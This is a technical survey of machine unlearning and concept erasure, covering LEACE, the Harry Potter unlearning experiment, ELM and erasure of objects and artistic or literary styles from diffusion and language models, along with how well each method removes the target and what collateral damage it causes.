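r(x) = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of x. W rescales x so that its variance is the same in every direction, P keeps only the directions in which the rescaled x correlates with the label, and W⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. For a label with two values, the formula simplifies. If Σ is the covariance matrix of x, and c is the covariance of x with z:

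r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

Take four equally common words, each with two numbers:

| Word | Label | Original x | After LEACE | First number set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| florist | noun | (4, 3) | (3, 3) | (0, 3) |
| bee | noun | (−2, −3) | (−3, −3) | (0, −3) |
| sell | verb | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| keep | verb | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

In the original numbers, the first minus the second is 1 for both nouns and −1 for both verbs, so a linear classifier can separate them perfectly. The nouns average (1, 0) and the verbs (−1, 0), so c is (0.5, 0). Σ has the rows (6, 5) and (5, 5), and the formula reduces to subtracting x₁ − x₂ from the first number. Afterwards both groups average (0, 0). Setting the first number to zero would also equalize the averages, but it would move the words by a mean squared distance of 6. LEACE moves them by 1 because it uses the correlation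 between the two numbers to rebuild most of the first number from the second.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

The label is still easy to recover in this example. After LEACE, the nouns lie at (3, 3) and (−3, −3) and the verbs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so distance from zero separates them perfectly. A small neural network could learn that rule. Even a linear cut-off that calls a word a noun when its first number exceeds 2 is right for three words out of four, while a constant guess is right for two. This does not contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss.

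*LEACE* offers no way to stop nonlinear classifiers from recovering a removed property. It conjectures that blocking all such classifiers without wrecking the representation is impossible without detailed knowledge of how the data was generated. In the worst case, a representation could hold the property in encrypted form, which no practical test would detect.

In a test on BERT, an early language model from Google, LEACE edited the model's representations of short biographies so that linear classifiers could guess the subject's gender no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The profession classifier had correctly identified men's and women's professions at different rates, and the typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But retraining the classifier on the edited representations raised the gap again, to 0.158.

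This is likely because LEACE equalizes the overall averages of men and women, while the gap is measured within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with chest X-rays. A hospital wants to share representations that reveal whether a patient has a collapsed lung, but not whether the patient has a chest tube. Suppose that 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of the others, and that a collapsed lung raises some score by 1. Patients with a tube would then average 0.6 higher. To equalize the overall averages while keeping the signal about the lung, an eraser has to lower the scores of patients with a tube by 0.6 relative to other patients with the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis can then use that shift to tell whether the patient has a tube.

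He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear erasure whenever the two labels are associated and the representation keeps any linear signal of the diagnosis. On real X-rays, the tube was still detectable after LEACE among patients with the same diagnosis. Their variant instead erases the property within each diagnosis group. This recovers most of the lost accuracy on the diagnosis, but people can still use the diagnosis to guess whether a patient has a tube.

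Concept scrubbing applies LEACE at every layer of a model. It fits the layers in order because a change at one layer alters the input to all later ones. Scrubbing part of speech from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. The loss of a Pythia model of similar size rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 obtained by predicting tokens from their frequency alone. The models evidently relied heavily on part of speech to predict text.

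None of this removes what a model knows about Harry Potter. LEACE changes the model's activations but not its weights, so anyone who has the weights can skip the erasure step. The label is also too coarse. A developer could label each text as being about Harry Potter or not and erase that distinction, but the model might still complete "Ron Weasley and Hermione" with "Granger", because that link is one of thousands of separate associations in the weights. *LEACE* leaves narrow concepts and tests of behaviour to later work.

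### The Harry Potter experiment

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, made the first well-known attempt to remove a whole subject from a language model. They wanted the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot to respond as if it had never come across the Harry Potter books. Gradient ascent on the novels was poorly suited to this. Ragata and Zhao (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, illustrate why with a passage in which Harry introduces himself. Raising the loss on that passage also teaches the model to forget how to use the words "my name is".

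Eldan and Russinovich instead worked out what a model unfamiliar with the books might have predicted at each point in the text, and trained the chatbot on those predictions:

1. Train a copy of the model further on the books. This reinforced copy brings up Harry Potter at the slightest opportunity, for example by completing "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione.
2. Compare the two models' scores for each possible next token. Where the reinforced copy gives a higher score, lower the original model's score in proportion to the rise.
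3. Have GPT-4 write a dictionary that swaps the books' distinctive names for invented ones, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. Run the translated text through the original model to see what it predicts for an unfamiliar story.
4. Combine both results into a generic prediction for every position in the books, and fine-tune the original model on the real text with these predictions as the right answers.

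Suppose in the second step the original model scores "Ron" at 5 and "two" at 4, and the reinforced copy scores them at 8 and 4. The score for "Ron" has risen by 3. Subtracting that full increase from the original score lowers "Ron" to 2, which makes "two" the better prediction.

In sample outputs, the model named a talking cat and a dragon as Harry Potter's two best friends and described Harry as a British actor, writer and director. When a prompt began "Ron and Hermione went", the model wrote that they went to the park to play basketball.

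Later tests found that the model retained much of its knowledge of Harry Potter. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that it answered correctly when questioned in Russian, and identified Harry as a character in novels by the English writer J. K. Rowling. A short reply, *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), argues that the removal was harder than Eldan and Russinovich had reported. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) collected inconsistent answers in English. In one, the model attributed *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* to a mystery writer called Chris Moriarty. In others, it denied that Rowling had written the series or that a series of that name existed. These denials don't resemble ignorance, because a model with no information about the books would have no basis for them.

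*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) reports a multiple-choice test about the books, with four options per question. The original chatbot scored 66.4% and the unlearned one 58.6%. If each model guessed at random when it couldn't answer a question, the original could answer about 55% of them and the unlearned model about 45%. By that measure, the method removed less than a fifth of the knowledge, although it almost completely changed the model's answers to open-ended questions.

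### Using the model's own judgement

The dictionary in the Harry Potter experiment covers only the terms that GPT-4 thought of. Gandikota and colleagues do without one by letting the model judge which text belongs to the concept. Their method is called ELM, for Erasure of Language Memory. A language model can act as a classifier because it assigns a probability to any text after any introduction. If it finds a passage far more probable after "written by an expert on Harry Potter" than after "written by a novice", then by Bayes' rule the passage is evidence of expertise. ELM uses this comparison to set a target for each next token:

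target(token) ∝ p(token) × [p(token | novice introduction) / p(token | expert introduction)]^η

The constant η sets the strength of the change, and the symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. With made-up numbers for the prefix "Harry studied at", and η = 1:

| Next word | No introduction | Expert | Novice | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hogwarts | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
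| Oxford | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| home | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

ELM then trains the model towards these targets. Unlike gradient ascent, ELM has a definite end point, at which the model gives "Hogwarts" a probability of 0.09. A second part of the objective keeps the original probabilities on other text. Smaller models must also be trained to continue text in the new manner, or they produce gibberish when a prompt mentions the concept. ELM trains only small matrices added to the early layers, where Gandikota and colleagues found intervention to be most precise.

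The Harry Potter test used 3,000 extracts from the novels. ELM lowered the model's quiz score to 38.3%, which corresponds to knowing about 18% of the answers and guessing the rest. RMU lowered it to 51.0%, though a more thorough search for settings might have improved that result. On a general knowledge test, ELM lowered the model's score by 1.7 percentage points, and Eldan and Russinovich's method lowered it by 3.9. ELM also brought the model close to chance on questions about hazardous biology and computer security.

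The formula suggests that knowledge is likely to survive if the model is about as likely to state it when writing as a novice as when writing as an expert, because the ratio is then close to 1 and the probability hardly changes. Almost everyone knows that Harry Potter is a wizard, so ELM should hide that fact less than it hides the rules of Quidditch. The instruction to write as a novice therefore partly determines what the concept includes.

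Gandikota and colleagues report that models treated with ELM lose some knowledge of related subjects and give fluent answers that don't always make sense. They tested ELM only in English, although Russian questions had exposed a weakness in the earlier method. Linear probes of the models' internal layers also scored near chance on the hazardous topics, but a linear probe would have missed the nouns and verbs in the LEACE example.

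### Looking for traces in the weights

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for what remains of a concept in the MLP layers after unlearning. For each of two 7-billion-parameter models, they chose ten concepts from ConceptVectors, a benchmark of concepts that language models know well. Unlearning might change the neurons' output vectors, which are stored in the weights, or only the activations, which determine how strongly the model draws on those vectors.

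The researchers unlearned each concept with gradient difference and with DPO, a form of preference optimization. The training texts came from the models' own pretraining data or a replica of it. They then restored one kind of component to its original state, a few layers at a time, and measured how much of the original output came back over ten questions about each concept:

recovery = 1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring)

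The error is the mean squared difference from the original model's scores for the next 30 tokens. A recovery of 1 means the original output has returned completely.

| What the researchers restored | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Output vectors, at any layer | Below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, in middle or late layers | Above 0.3 |
| MLP activations, in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| MLP activations and attention outputs together | Above 0.9 at best |

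High recovery from restored activations is weak evidence by itself, because those activations come from the original model and may already contain the answers. The result for output vectors is stronger evidence. Restoring the original vectors made no difference, so changes to them can't have caused the apparent forgetting. The unlearned model's own vectors were also still usable, since the restored activations produced the right words through them.

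This may also explain some of the collateral damage. The last layers help produce every answer, so turning their activations up or down also affects answers to unrelated questions. Across four fine-tuning methods, Hong and colleagues found that the more a model's answers about the target changed, the more its answers about other subjects changed.

### Letting the model list what it knows

A developer may not have the texts from which a model learned about a person. Yamashita and colleagues therefore use the model to generate the forget set, the text to be unlearned. They define a concept as an entity and every fact that mentions it. They prompt the model for subject–relation–object triples about the person and use the original model to check each one. They turn the valid triples into sentences, split each sentence after the person's name, and train the model to assign a lower probability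 to the text that follows. They then prompt the partly unlearned model for more triples, so that each round targets facts it still produces. Before the first round, they also collect longer descriptions of the person from the original model, which they unlearn without splitting.

They tried this on 30 real people, one at a time. In one test, the model had to fill in the person's name in a Wikipedia text, and in the other, a missing fact about the person. They counted only the questions that the original model had answered correctly. These are the results for Mistral 7B, with gradient ascent as the training method throughout:

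| Text to unlearn | Target's name | Target's facts | Other people's names | Other people's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article | 0% | 0% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| Triples only | 80.1% | 23.9% | 83.5% | 95.9% |
| Descriptions only | 0% | 0% | 17.0% | 33.1% |
| Triples and descriptions | 0% | 0% | 69.8% | 84.0% |

Using Wikipedia articles made the model forget the target person and nearly everyone else. Using triples did little damage, but the model could usually still recognize the person from a description. Combining the two worked much better than using either alone.

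The zeros in the last row are surprising because the triples included only 38% of the facts the model could state about the target before unlearning, yet afterwards it could state none of them. Either the unlearning spread from the listed facts to the unlisted ones, or the model learned to fail whenever the person came up. When the researchers prompted for particular relations, such as place of birth, the triples covered 88% of the facts. The target scores stayed at zero, and the scores for other people rose to 74.2% and 89.1%. A fuller list therefore mainly helped preserve the model's knowledge of other people, presumably because the model needed less of the blunter training on whole descriptions.

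A list of this kind can only contain what a model recalls when asked. Calderon and colleagues found that even leading models fail to recall many facts they have encoded. Such facts would be missing both from the triples and from a test limited to questions the original model answered correctly.

### Furniture without tables

An image generator makes it easier than a text model to check whether a concept's members have disappeared along with its name, because people can look at the pictures instead of asking many questions. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion, a model that starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture matching a prompt. They sorted 79 everyday objects into 11 categories and wrote 64 prompts for each object, varying its size, colour and material (for example,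 "a small red metallic chair").

When they erased the category "furniture", every method stopped the model from drawing furniture in response to that word. Every method also left it able to draw a dining table when the prompt asked for one. After they erased "animal", all the edited models still drew dogs. The table shows how often an image classifier still recognized the erased category when the prompts named its members:

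| Erased category | Original model | Six edited models |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 97.0% | 89.4–97.0% |
| Animal | 92.6% | 89.7–94.8% |
| Vehicle | 95.7% | 91.6–95.4% |
| Food | 94.3% | 87.9–93.8% |
| Accessory | 91.7% | 75.4–81.6% |
| Kitchen | 94.5% | 58.9–66.1% |
| Indoor | 86.0% | 57.4–62.2% |

In seven of the 11 categories, all six methods left the figure above 80%. The drops were larger for "kitchen" and "indoor", perhaps because these words describe a place more than a kind of object. Erasing "kitchen" could remove a typical background but leave the fork in front of it.

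Most of these methods change either the layers that connect the words of a prompt to parts of the picture or the component that encodes the prompt. This helps explain the failure. The model learned from pictures captioned "furniture" and from pictures captioned "dining table", so changing what it draws for the first term needn't change what it draws for the second. Researchers use the same methods to erase artists' styles, which they also call concepts.

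The edits missed some members of the erased categories and damaged related concepts that the models should have kept. After four of the methods erased "cup", the classifier found cups in fewer than 10% of the images that should have had one. Its detection rate for wine glasses, which the models were supposed to keep, fell from 91% to 41–47%. In the illustrated examples, models that had lost "bird" still drew a red bird, and models that had lost "blue couch" could no longer draw a blue chair. Across all objects, the edited models drew 23–34% of the variants they should have lost and 53–67% of the concepts they should have kept. The original model drew about 92% of both.

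After an object was erased, its attributes could also move to other objects. When prompted for a large couch and a donut, models with "couch" erased often drew a large donut. Attributes moved this way in about 35% of the original model's images and 52–61% of the edited models' images.

Listing a concept's members helps to some extent, but it matters whether they are erased together or one at a time. When Saha and colleagues erased an object and all its size, colour and material variants at once, the models still drew couches and teddy bears. Erasing the variants one after another worked much better, though two of the methods still produced something like a couch.

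### Methods that use a hierarchy

A method could use the relationship between a broad concept, such as "animal", and a narrower one, such as "dog", when it decides what to change. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) use such relationships to keep the erasure of many narrow concepts from damaging the broader one. They found that as developers erase more celebrities from an image generator, it gradually loses the ability to draw a person at all. Erasing 30 kinds of bird has a similar effect on its ability to draw birds in general.

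Their method, SuPLoRA, has a language model sort the targets into groups and name a parent for each, such as "bird" for jays, macaws and bald eagles. Each group shares one small update to the layers that read the prompt. If a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, the edited layer computes:

output = Wh + ABh

Tu and colleagues fix the matrix B in advance, and training changes only A. They choose B so that Bh is approximately zero when h represents the parent concept, "bird". The extra term then stays near zero whatever A becomes, and the layer responds to "bird" almost as before. Bh is not zero for "macaw", so training can adjust A to suppress "macaw".

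SuPLoRA erased 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four pornographic concepts together. A classifier still recognized the erased celebrities in 7.5% of the images and the erased objects in 4.2%, compared with 6.3% and 9.2% after MACE, the earlier method that SuPLoRA builds on. The difference was larger for objects that should have stayed, which the classifier recognized 65.0% of the time after SuPLoRA and 50.6% after MACE.

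The hierarchy may contribute only a little to protecting the parent concepts. Tu and colleagues measured how well pictures of these concepts matched their prompts. An ordinary update that trains both A and B scored 25.19. Freezing B at random values raised the score to 26.08, and choosing B to protect the parent raised it to 26.21. Most of the gain therefore came from limiting what training could change. Grouping the concepts also cut the size of the updates to a quarter.

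The "hierarchical" in the name of another recent method, *HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), refers to the layers of the network. It too restricts edits to directions that barely affect a chosen set of other concepts, which the developer has to list. SuPLoRA lets a developer remove macaws and keep birds, but someone who wants to remove all birds would still have to name the species.

### Whether a concept has a definite extension

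An erasure algorithm needs some version of a concept's extension, the set of things the concept applies to, and someone has to write that list. The choices can be arbitrary. In Saha and colleagues' benchmark, the furniture category consists of chairs, couches, beds, dining tables, toilets and potted plants. Benches are classed as "outdoor" and sinks as appliances, while wardrobes and bookshelves are missing because the image dataset had no labels for them. A method could therefore get a perfect score for erasing furniture and still generate benches, wardrobes and bookshelves.

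Some requests specify exactly what to remove, such as thirty named celebrities or the pages of a novel. "Harry Potter" is less definite, and each removal method uses a different substitute for it. A dictionary of names defines the subject by its vocabulary, so it includes "Ron", a name shared by many people outside the books. Under Yamashita and colleagues' definition, the concept of Harry includes the fact that he studied at Hogwarts, but not the fact that Hogwarts has four houses, because Harry is neither the subject nor the object of that fact. Removing the whole fictional world would require applying the definition again to Hogwarts, and then to everything connected with Hogwarts, with no obvious place to stop.

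Concepts also overlap. The fact that Rowling wrote the Harry Potter books is about both Rowling and Harry Potter, so removing every fact about the books also removes some of the model's information about her. Most triples connect two entities in this way, so a developer can rarely remove every fact about one concept and leave all the others complete.

ELM doesn't need a list of what belongs to a concept, because it treats membership as a matter of degree. A word belongs to the concept to the extent that the model gives it a higher probability in an expert's text than in a novice's. This suits a vague subject better than a list does, but nobody can inspect the concept's boundary in advance, and it may differ between models.

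A developer can give an algorithm examples from both sides of a concept's boundary and let it work out the rest. Whoever requested the removal has to decide the borderline cases, such as whether a bench is furniture, because training data can't settle them. These cases also make the best test. A developer could leave benches and wardrobes out of the training examples, write down which of them should disappear, and then see what the model draws.

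## Style

A model that writes "My aunt kept bees, resentfully, behind the chapel" may have taken the style from Mara Venn's memoir, even if the memoir mentions no aunt or bees. Removing every fact about Venn from the model wouldn't necessarily stop it from writing such sentences.

Style is hard to specify as a target because it is present throughout a work. A developer can pick out the sentences that state a fact, but every sentence of the memoir is in Venn's style, including those whose content the model should keep. A style also has no members to list, as furniture does, and testers can't check for it with questions that have right answers. They have to judge how closely new work resembles the author's, and there will always be some resemblance because writers of the same period and genre share many habits.

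Most research on removing styles concerns painters and image generators. Much less exists on writing.

### Erasing a painter's style

Stable Diffusion turns random noise into a picture in a series of steps. At each step, it predicts the noise in the current image twice, once with the user's prompt and once without, and uses the difference between the two predictions to steer the picture towards the prompt.

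ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced, trains the model to steer the other way. Let x be the current noisy image and c the prompt to erase, such as "Van Gogh". Let e(x, c) and e(x) be the original model's noise predictions with and without that prompt. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the training target, here without the step number:

target = e(x) − η · [e(x, c) − e(x)]

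Training minimizes the squared difference between this target and the edited model's prediction for the prompt "Van Gogh". The constant η sets the strength of the edit. Suppose that for one value in the image, the original model predicts 0.30 without a prompt and 0.50 with "Van Gogh". With η = 1, the target is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, so the name now lowers the prediction by 0.20 instead of raising it by that amount. With η = 0, the name would have no effect.

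Adding and subtracting noise predictions corresponds to multiplying and dividing probabilities. In those terms, ESD aims for:

target probability ∝ p(picture) × [p(picture) / p(picture | c)]^η

ELM uses a similar formula for text, but with a novice's text in place of the unprompted model. Both methods make an output less likely to the extent that the concept makes it more likely.

ESD needs no paintings, because a frozen copy of the original model supplies both predictions. To erase a style, its developers used the artist's name as the prompt, set η to 1 and trained for 1,000 steps. They changed only the cross-attention layers, which connect the words of a prompt to the picture. This version, ESD-x, is meant for content named in the prompt. Another version, ESD-u, changes the other layers and is meant for content such as nudity, which should disappear regardless of the prompt.

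### Scoring the result

People can compare the edited model's pictures with the artist's real work. The ESD user study used 1,000 pictures generated from prompts such as "art in the style of" an artist, covering both the erased artists and similar ones. A style classifier, trained to name the artist a picture most resembles, can automate the comparison. More often, researchers use CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. If pictures made from "a painting in the style of Van Gogh" match those words less well after the edit, researchers take this as a sign that the style has weakened.

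*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared ESD with seven other methods in this way. ESD had the lowest CLIP scores for Van Gogh (20.10) and Monet (19.73), but it also changed pictures unrelated to either painter. The researchers measured this change with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between two sets of images. For ordinary captions, the FID between pictures made before and after erasing Van Gogh was 13.60 with ESD and 7.15 with the researchers' own method.

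CLIP scores depend heavily on the test. The erasure method MACE scored 23.49 for Van Gogh in that comparison, but 27.74 in the one in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026), although both used Stable Diffusion 1.4. The unedited model scored 29.21 in the second comparison, so MACE appears to have had little effect there.

Upman and colleagues also report what erasing Van Gogh does to other painters. The first column of figures is the CLIP score for Van Gogh, and the rest are FIDs, so lower is better throughout:

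| Method | Van Gogh | Monet | Picasso | Caravaggio | Andy Warhol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 28.80 | 138.7 | 71.7 | 73.1 | 70.3 |
| MACE | 27.74 | 69.8 | 65.8 | 75.4 | 83.4 |
| SPM | 24.78 | 32.3 | 62.3 | 61.5 | 58.3 |
| AdaVD | 24.87 | 2.7 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| CARE | 23.63 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 8.6 |

Concept Ablation hardly reduced the match with Van Gogh's style and greatly changed pictures in Monet's style. AdaVD and CARE, Upman and colleagues' own method, did far less damage. Both leave the weights unchanged and subtract something from the representation of the prompt during generation. A gate turns on the subtraction only when the prompt's words are close enough to the target, so a prompt for a Caravaggio may barely trigger it. The gate is a sensible way to protect other painters' styles, but the target style remains in the weights.

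Another measure, LPIPS, estimates how different two pictures look to a person. In the tests in *DuMo* (2025), erasing Van Gogh with ESD-x changed pictures in his style by 0.40 and pictures in other artists' styles by 0.26. Another method, UCE, changed them by 0.25 and 0.05. The larger change to the Van Gogh pictures isn't clearly an advantage, because *DuMo* notes that ESD also altered their structure. A high LPIPS score can result from losing either the brushwork or the subject, and someone who asks for a wheat field by Van Gogh should presumably still get the same wheat field, painted in some other way.

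*From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) compared eight methods and found that the top-scoring method depended on the measure. MACE lowered the CLIP score most. ESD-x produced the largest change in a style descriptor designed to depend little on a picture's subject. The paper's own method, CAPE, changed texture statistics most. It also kept 97.5% of the objects named in the prompts recognizable, compared with 93.4% for ESD-x. The test was small, with seven styles, three prompts per style and five pictures per prompt.

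CAPE weakens a set of directions in the model's internal representation that it has identified with the style, and this lowered the CLIP style score by 2.7 points. In a control experiment, weakening the same number of random directions lowered the score by 1.7 points. More than half of the apparent style suppression could therefore come from disturbing the picture in any way, which suggests caution about all such scores.

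### How widely a style is spread

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether erasing a style requires changes to more of the model than erasing an object or a celebrity does. They started with an original model and an edited one from which a concept had successfully disappeared. They then copied one cross-attention layer at a time from the edited model into the original and measured how much of the concept this suppressed. After converting the 16 results into shares that add up to 1, they calculated:

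dispersion = 1 / (16 × the sum of the squared shares)

If one layer does all the work, the dispersion is 1/16, or about 0.06. If all 16 contribute equally, it is 1. These are the averages for more than 70 concepts of each kind:

| | Artist's style | Object | Celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 0.702 | 0.635 | 0.229 |
| Share of the most important layer | 20.9% | 26.2% | 72.4% |
| Share of the top three | 48.4% | 53.9% | 83.6% |
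| Share of the top five | 65.8% | 70.0% | 89.3% |

Styles were the most dispersed across layers. When the researchers copied several layers at once, starting with the most important, suppression also increased more slowly for styles. An edit limited to a few layers would therefore leave more of a style intact than of an object.

The difference between styles and objects is small, however. Multiplying the dispersion by 16 gives the equivalent number of equally important layers, which is about 11 for a style, 10 for an object and 4 for a celebrity. In these figures, only celebrities are compact and local compared with styles, although Zhang and colleagues describe objects that way. The contrast with celebrities is uncertain because they scored celebrities with a face detector and the other concepts with CLIP. The experiment also measures where an edit has its effect, which may differ from where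 the original model represents the concept. A method that spreads its changes over many layers could make any concept look dispersed.

They also measured collateral damage. For each erased concept, they chose 24 others: eight closely related, eight moderately related and eight distant. If the damage were spread evenly, each group would suffer a third of it. After erasing an object, the closely related group suffered 39.4% and the distant group 29.4%. After erasing a style, the split was almost even, at 34.5% and 32.5%. A second way of measuring damage gave similar results. Developers usually protect a target's neighbours by putting them in the retain set, but for a style this would miss much of the damage. These figures measure each group's share of the damage, not its overall size.

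### Style in language models

Hardly anyone has tried to remove a particular author's style from a language model. In 2023, Hartmann and colleagues could only suggest adapting methods built for other purposes. A developer could fine-tune a copy of the model on the unwanted style, then subtract the resulting change in weights from the original model. A developer could also disconnect the parts of the model whose removal makes the unwanted text hard to predict without affecting predictions of other text. Before training, developers could limit the amount of text by each author or have another model rewrite it in a generic style.

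Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, tested whether making a model unlearn an author's text also makes its output resemble the author's style less. They chose eleven Dutch authors from before 1900, with about three works each, and had language models translate passages into modern Dutch and English. They also had a language model write a request for each passage, asking for a scene "in the style of" the work or author and mentioning its characters, settings or events. This gave about 500 pairs of requests and passages.

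The researchers fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on all the pairs, separately for each language. They then used NPO to unlearn about 130 pairs while keeping about 350. The forget set contained all the work of some authors and only certain books by others.

To score the results, they built PSALM, a set of tests in which a model judge, GPT-5-nano, compares each output with the original passage. For writing style, the judge examines vocabulary, sentence structure, rhythm, rhetorical habits, paragraph organization and tone. It gives vocabulary and sentence structure the most weight and tone the least. For narrative voice, it considers features such as point of view and how close the narrator is to the characters. Other tests cover characters, plot, the sequence of scenes and the fictional world. Each test gives a score of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, where 0 means clearly different and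 1 means identical or nearly so.

The table gives average scores, with English before Dutch where there are two figures:

| Works and measure | Original model | Fine-tuned | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| To forget: style and voice | 0.18 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.97 | about 0.25–0.35 |
| To forget: characters, plot, scenes and world | 0.21 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.95 | about 0.15–0.35 |
| To keep: style and voice | 0.30 / 0.23 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.84 / 0.88 |
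| To keep: characters, plot, scenes and world | 0.27 / 0.25 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.83 / 0.81 |

Exact recitation of the works to be forgotten fell from nearly every passage to none. Style scores for these works also fell steeply, but stayed above those of the original model. Some outputs were still very similar to the source, especially in their characters and fictional world. Style scores for the works to be kept remained high, but exact recitation of them dropped from 100% to 55% in English and from 95% to 45% in Dutch. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that NPO reduces stylistic similarity without eliminating it, and that stylistic memorization is distinct from verbatim memorization.

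The first conclusion is weaker than it looks from the table, because the models didn't all get the same prompts. The fine-tuned and unlearned models got the detailed requests from the training data, while the original model got only abstract scenarios and themes. A request that names the characters and asks for a particular author's style should produce a closer match from any model, and this alone might explain the rise from 0.18 to about 0.3. The original English model also scored 0.30 on the works to keep before it had trained on any of these passages, so a score of about 0.3 doesn't prove that a style has survived.

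The second conclusion has a different problem, which is that the test did not separate style from recitation. The fine-tuned English model recited essentially every passage, and a recited passage matches the original in style, plot and everything else. All the scores therefore had to fall together when unlearning stopped the recitation. Recitation also explains at least part of the high scores on the works to keep, since the model could still recite about half of those passages exactly. Isolating style would require an authorship test on new scenes with different characters and events.

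A retrained baseline would also have helped, and with a model this small it would have taken little compute. The baseline would be a copy fine-tuned only on the works to keep. For every few passages it missed, it would have trained on about ten others from the same period, all translated by the same models, so it might have scored 0.3 too. For authors with only some books removed, the baseline would have trained on the rest and should have kept their style. The published averages combine these authors with those whose work was removed entirely, so even a perfect unlearning method might not score zero.

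The judge adds some uncertainty. It gave the expected score about 95% of the time on 50 pairs of texts that the researchers wrote to represent known degrees of similarity, which shows that it applies their definitions consistently. But no literary scholars or lawyers rated the outputs, and Scharrenberg and Sun say that comparing the judge with such experts is the most urgent next step. They also warn that the translators may have given all the texts a common style, which the judge could mistake for the original authors' styles. The model's size and near-total memorization make it risky to extend the figures to a large model that has read an author once among millions of others. Such a model might recite very little of an author and still imitate the style well, and unlearning exact passages would then have much less text to target.

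### Separating a style from its elements

Venn sets off adverbs with commas, keeps her sentences short and mentions family disappointments in passing. Many other writers share each of these habits, so if a developer made the model worse at all of them, it would also get worse at imitating those writers.

Upman and colleagues make the same argument about paintings. The direction that represents a painter inside the model also contains colour and brushstroke patterns that other painters share, so removing the whole direction damages them as well. CARE therefore replaces the target's direction t with:

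d = (C + γI)⁻¹ t

C records how strongly a small set of other painters uses each direction, and I is the identity matrix. A smaller γ makes CARE protect those painters more.

A made-up case with two numbers shows the effect. The first number stands for loose brushwork and the second for swirls. Van Gogh is (4, 1), and Monet, the only painter to protect, is (2, 0). C then has 4 and 0 on its diagonal. With γ = 0.2, the value that Upman and colleagues used for styles, d is (4/4.2, 1/0.2), or about (0.95, 5). It points almost entirely towards the swirls. With the gate fully open for both painters, removing each direction gives:

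| Painter | Original | After removing t | After removing d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | (4, 1) | (0, 0) | (3.7, −0.7) |
| Monet | (2, 0) | (0.1, −0.5) | (1.9, −0.4) |

Removing t takes away nearly all of Monet's brushwork. Removing d preserves it, but also preserves most of Van Gogh's, taking away only the swirls. Whether the result still looks like a Van Gogh depends on how much of his style was in the brushwork. CARE can remove what distinguishes a painter from the others on the list, so changing the list would change what is erased for the same painter.

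Style is also mixed with content. CAPE tries to separate them by comparing three prompts, such as an apple by Van Gogh, a house by Van Gogh and an apple by Monet, and looking for directions that the two Van Goghs share but the two apples don't. On new examples, the chosen directions scored 10.16 for shared style and 10.17 for shared content. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that style and content overlap heavily in the model, noting that an apple by Van Gogh may have a different shape from one by Monet. But the two scores were nearly equal for random directions too, so the measure may be poor at distinguishing style from content. Zhang and colleagues expect CAPE to have more trouble with styles that depend on distorted objects or unusual composition. Cubism would be an example, since removing the distortion from a cubist face also changes the face.

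A style could still be distinctive as a combination of habits. Suppose Venn has four habits, each found in one writer in ten. If the habits were independent, only one writer in 10,000 would have all four. A model could in principle avoid that combination and still use each habit separately. This would remove her style without harming other writers, except the few who write like her. None of these experiments shows that an unlearning method can do this. Even then, a user who knew the four habits could ask for them one by one.

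### Removing the artist's name

Deleting Van Gogh's name from prompts is the easiest way to try to stop a model from imitating him, but it can fail. Zhang and colleagues found that such a filter failed when the prompt described his brushstrokes and colours without naming him, or disguised his name with misspellings, other languages or unusual characters. They present this as a comparison of sample pictures, which doesn't show how often the filter fails.

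Removing the name inside the model can also fail because the text encoder mixes information between words before the image generator uses them (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Semantic Surgery*). The meaning of "Van Gogh" spreads to the representations of the other words in the prompt, so the generator may still be able to reconstruct the style after the representation of the name is removed. The generator's learned tendencies can also bring a concept back when no trace of it remains in the prompt. *Semantic Surgery* subtracts the concept from the representation of the whole prompt, without changing the model's weights. If a detector still finds the concept in the finished picture, the method subtracts more and generates the picture again.

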